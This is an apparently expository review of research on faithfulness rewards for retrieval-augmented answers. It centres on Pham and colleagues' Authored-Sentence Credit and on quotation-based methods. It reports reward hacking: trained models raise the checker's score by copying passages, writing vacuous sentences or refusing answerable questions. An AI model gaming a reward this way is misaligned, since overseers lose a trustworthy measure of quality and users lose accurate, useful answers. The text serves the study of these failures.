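Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts and s_a the share of the authored ones. The number of accepted sentences is then n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a. Dividing by n and writing ρ for n_c/n, the share of copied sentences, gives

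R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, R rises with ρ even when s_a stays the same.

In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with their errors marked, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so realistic values are s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981. If ρ rises from 0.388 to 0.728, the reward rises from 0.878 + 0.388 × 0.103 ≈ 0.918 to about 0.953, although the authored sentences are no better supported than before.

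This illustration combines figures from different data sets. The values of ρ are the copy shares of Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, measured in words rather than sentences. With the checker's acceptance rates for that model on ASQA (84.7% for authored sentences and 95.8% for copied ones), the reward would rise by a similar amount, from about 0.890 to 0.928.

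Pham and colleagues found the gap between copied and authored sentences in all four models they tested, on each of four data sets. The human labels show that copying does avoid errors, and that the gap isn't simply the checker's mistake. But a higher reward doesn't distinguish a model that has become better at supporting its own statements from one that has just stopped making them.

A stricter definition of copying would not remove the incentive to copy. Even among authored sentences that did more than restate the question, the checker accepted 91% of those closest in wording to the passages but only 75% of those furthest from them. Tan and colleagues' probability-based reward probably creates a similar incentive.

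### What the model learned instead

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They used GRPO alone, GRPO with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and GRPO with a penalty for copying. They also trained two versions with DPO. The table shows the results on ASQA.

| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Exact match | Copied words | Vacuous | Refusals |
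|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 45.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 27.6 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 41.8 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 53.4% | 16.9% | 1.7% |
| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4 | 59.7 | 43.8 | 44.9% | 21.5% | 6.1% |

The vacuous column shows the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question. Exact match is the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

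GRPO alone raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9, but it cut the average answer from 74 words to 14 and exact match from 45.5 to 27.6. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying cannot explain the whole increase, because only 95.8% of copied sentences were accepted before training. The model must also have become more selective about what it copied or wrote, which is easier in a 14-word answer.

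Llama 3.1 8B's reward rose even as its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

**The KL penalty** kept Qwen's copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled, and answers became shorter and more often vacuous. A stronger penalty would not fix this. In the exact solution given earlier, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(R/β), so at any β the optimum favours whatever raises R, whether that is better grounding or a shortcut, and increasing β weakens the preference for both.

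An older experiment shows the same pattern. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model for writing one-sentence news summaries that followed from the article. With a weak KL penalty, the share of summaries that passed their checker rose from 64% to 95%, and the share of words taken from the article rose from 69% to 75%. With a stronger penalty and less random sampling, the figures were 83% and 72%.

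That experiment is also evidence that a support reward need not harm the writing. Human raters judged 57% of the summaries from the weakly penalised model to be fully supported, compared with 27% before, and found them more concise and better at covering the main point. Perhaps the reward helped more there because the original summaries had so many real errors. Qwen started with a reward of 87.1, so it had less to gain from better grounding.

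Pham and colleagues added a copy penalty, making the reward R − λc, where c is the share of copied words. They set λ to the difference in support between sentences the model copied and those it wrote itself, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied words, so they avoid the penalty. The reward stayed at 92.0, which was possible only if the checker accepted most of the refusals as supported.

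A λ of just 0.071 was enough to have this effect on this model because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group is otherwise fully supported, a difference of a few hundredths decides which ones training reinforces. Many of the resulting refusals were wrong. Across all the models and data sets, an AI judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of the cases where a model trained with this penalty declined.

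*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in customer-support agents. Rewarding only the precision of an agent's claims reduced hallucinations, but the agent gave fewer text answers and met fewer customers' needs than one also rewarded for coverage.

**DPO.** Each pair consisted of two of the original model's own answers, with the higher-R answer as the chosen one. Training on these pairs raised the copy share to 53.4%. In the copy-matched version, the answers in each pair differed by at most two percentage points in copying and one sentence in length, but training still raised the copy share to 44.9%. One possible reason is that the checker gives higher scores to wording close to the passages, and matching on exact copies does not remove this effect.

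DPO did far less damage than GRPO alone, but the comparison is uneven because DPO's loss includes the reference model and this GRPO run had no KL penalty. GRPO with the penalty had the same exact-match score as ordinary DPO. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

### How Authored-Sentence Credit works

Pham and colleagues' solution, *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), changes both the reward and the advantage in GRPO. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

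1. It is not copied.
2. It is not vacuous.
3. The checker finds that the passages support it.

A sentence that fails any test gets a credit of 0. Otherwise, if p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, its credit is

r = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 = 1 + log₂ p

This is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1. A sentence that barely passes therefore gets almost no reward, while one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85.

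The second change is to compare sentences with each other instead of comparing whole answers. On the original models' answers, GRPO's whole-answer advantage would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the *grounded* ones (those that pass all three tests), so it barely distinguishes copying from grounded writing. These figures exclude sentences whose answers had an advantage of zero. The whole-answer advantage does push against errors, since it would have discouraged 79% of the unsupported authored sentences.

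ASC instead takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the credits of all sentences in all the answers sampled for a question. The advantage of a sentence is

a = (r − μ)/σ

and every token in the sentence receives it. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid division by zero.)

Suppose a customer asks the railway assistant, "How do I get a refund on an advance ticket?" The model receives sections 7 and 12 of the rules as context and writes two three-sentence answers. The probabilities in this example are invented.

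| Answer | Sentence | Type | p | Credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Passengers may return an unused advance ticket up to 24 hours before departure." | Copied | 0.99 | 0 | +1 | −0.99 |
| A | "Advance tickets can be refunded." | Vacuous | 0.95 | 0 | +1 | −0.99 |
| A | "You lose €10 of what you paid." | Grounded | 0.80 | 0.68 | +1 | +0.71 |
| B | "Hand the ticket back at least a day before you travel." | Grounded | 0.90 | 0.85 | −1 | +1.13 |
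| B | "We keep €10 and send the rest to your card." | Grounded | 0.90 | 0.85 | −1 | +1.13 |
| B | "The money arrives within five working days." | Unsupported | 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |

Under the original reward, answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so GRPO gives every sentence in A an advantage of +1 and every sentence in B an advantage of −1. This reinforces A's copied and vacuous sentences and discourages B's two good ones. Deleting the sentence about five working days would raise B's reward to 1, but so would keeping only one supported sentence.

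For ASC, the six credits have a mean of 0.396 and a standard deviation of 0.400. The three grounded sentences get positive advantages and the other three get −0.99. Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence earns credit.

The example also shows a drawback, which is that the exact quotation from section 7 gets the same advantage as the invented promise about five working days. This makes sense if the aim is to teach the model to write grounded sentences of its own, but the quotation would serve a customer much better.

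### Results in 20 settings

Pham and colleagues trained four models with ASC and tested each on five data sets, three of which they had not used in training. They used Gemma 4 31B, which was not involved in training, to check whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The *authored error rate* is the share of these sentences that it rejected. Across the 20 combinations of model and data set, ASC lowered this rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%, as counted by another checker not used in training.

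The next table shows averages over the five data sets before and after training with ASC.

| Model | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
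| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20 settings, so the lower error rate does not come merely from adding supported ones.

Both new tests contributed to the result. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test for Qwen3.5-9B, its average copy share rose to 33%, above the original model's 28%. Removing the vacuity test raised the share of vacuous sentences from 13% to 19% and the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the unfamiliar data sets, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

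The comparison with other training methods depends partly on what counts as a shortcut. Pham and colleagues counted one if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length. By this rule, ASC showed no shortcuts, while three other methods showed at least one in 55 of their 60 results. One of the three was a *sentence reward*, which, like ASC, compares sentences with sentences but credits any supported sentence, even if it is copied or vacuous.

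The sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. It counts as a shortcut mostly because it copied more than the original models, by a median of 3.8 points. Raising the limit on extra copying from three points to ten reduces the number of settings where ASC had the lowest error rate among methods without a shortcut from 18 to 8. ASC has a clearer advantage in supported authored text, averaging more such sentences than the sentence reward on every model.

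Human annotators confirmed that ASC reduced errors, though perhaps by less than Gemma's judgments suggest. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a data set of questions that call for explanations, they checked one authored sentence from Llama 3.1 8B before training and one after. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and data set imply a reduction of 38%. The human sample is small enough that the two results could be consistent.

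Two AI judges also compared whole answers, with instructions to treat quoting as neither good nor bad and not to reward length. The table shows how often they preferred each trained model's answer to the original model's, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training | Reward | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | – | – |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.7 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 90.2 | 34.8% | 30.8% |
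| Sentence reward | 92.2 | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| ASC | 90.6 | 51.0% | 49.1% |

All four methods raised the reward, but none produced answers that the judges clearly preferred to the original ones. ASC made the model's own sentences more reliable without lowering the judged quality of its answers, and the sentence reward nearly did the same. In 75 pairs, human annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original 12 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the other pairs as ties.

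An example helps explain why more supported sentences did not make the answers much better. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the original Qwen3.5-4B wrote that the state does not tax lottery winnings. This overstated the passage, because California does tax winnings from elsewhere. The model trained with the KL penalty said the passages did not contain the answer, although they did. ASC's answer got the state and federal rules right, but then added a sentence about choosing between a lump sum and annual payments, which the passage supports but which is irrelevant to the tax rate.

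ASC also made models decline too rarely. When the original models refused, the passages usually did lack the answer (85% of 575 cases, according to Gemma). After ASC, the models answered most of these questions, but the judge clearly preferred the original refusals, with ASC winning 32% of 181 comparisons. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in ASC's answers to such questions were unsupported, so the problem was probably that the answers reported accurate but unhelpful material. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified refusals.

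The experiments used only models with up to 9 billion parameters and ran each competing method once. The copy test detects only exact matches, so a model could pass it by changing a few words. ASC does not seem to have taught models to do this, since it produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 settings.

### When readers want the exact words

A system should copy its source when even an accurate paraphrase is a risk, as it is for aircraft technicians. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) explains that they must follow the procedures in the manufacturer's manual or other approved data. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that rewording such a procedure may break compliance with it.

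Pham and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an ordinary faithfulness reward already provides verbatim quotation where an application needs it, but their results make that doubtful. GRPO alone taught Qwen to copy, but the answers contained far fewer of the expected facts than before, and the model never declined to answer. A technician needs the right passage in full, but this reward only checks that what the model wrote is supported.

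Training can target copying more carefully by also filtering candidate answers for support, relevance and fluency. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, using DPO to teach models to copy more, with preference pairs built from only 365 examples. On FaithEval, a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama 3 8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for a model trained with Bi and colleagues' method.

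Copying may not have caused that lead. Of the 365 examples, 241 came from FaithEval itself, although Long and colleagues removed those from the test. They also added the correct final answer to the best copying response and wrong final answers to the others, so the model learned from these pairs to choose the right answer as well as to copy.

Constrained Hybrid Decoding, a method by Signé and colleagues, guarantees exact quotation without any training. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. The software then sets the probability of every token to zero unless it continues a passage word for word or closes the bracket. After the closing bracket, the model can return to its own words. A railway answer might read: "You can return the ticket [up to 24 hours before departure], but you'll pay [a fee of €10]."

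In tests with three open models, between 98.1% and 100% of the bracketed quotes matched a passage exactly. The few failures apparently occurred when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which did not trigger the constraint. When the researchers prompted the same models to put quotes in brackets without the constraint, accuracy fell as low as 37.1% on one set of medical questions.

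The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets, so a model can still quote the wrong passage or misstate the rule around the quotation. With Mistral Nemo, the constraint made quotes match the expected answer more often on one medical set (41.5% instead of 30.9%), but less often on aerospace questions with distracting passages (26.0% instead of 29.9%). It also increased answer time on long medical documents from about 2 seconds to 6. The aerospace questions came from a general reading test, so the method still needs testing on the maintenance manuals it is meant for.

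In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) went further and removed free writing. They numbered the lines of clinical guidelines and had a model return only the numbers of the lines that answered a question. Software then printed those lines, so the answer could not contain invented text. Three clinicians reviewed answers to 96 questions about acute hospital care. They rated 62.5% of the answers "just right" for completeness and found no major omissions, although 29% included unnecessary material.

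A second method had the model copy the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely. Its answers were less than half as long, but 16.7% had major omissions, which a faithfulness score would not detect. The clinicians rated only these two extraction methods, so their ratings do not show whether either is safer than an ordinary written answer.

Quotations also make answers faster to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that people took about three times as long to check cited sentences in the most freely written answers as in answers built from quotes. But participants found the freely written answers more fluent and much more useful than bare extracts.

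For many assistants, the best answer would probably combine quotation and paraphrase. The railway assistant could quote the deadline and the fee, where the exact terms matter, and explain the steps in its own words. ASC would discourage a sentence that consisted mostly of such a quotation. It could instead give clearly marked quotations an advantage of zero rather than the lowest in the group, though nobody seems to have tested this. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage them directly, and software could check that they match the source.
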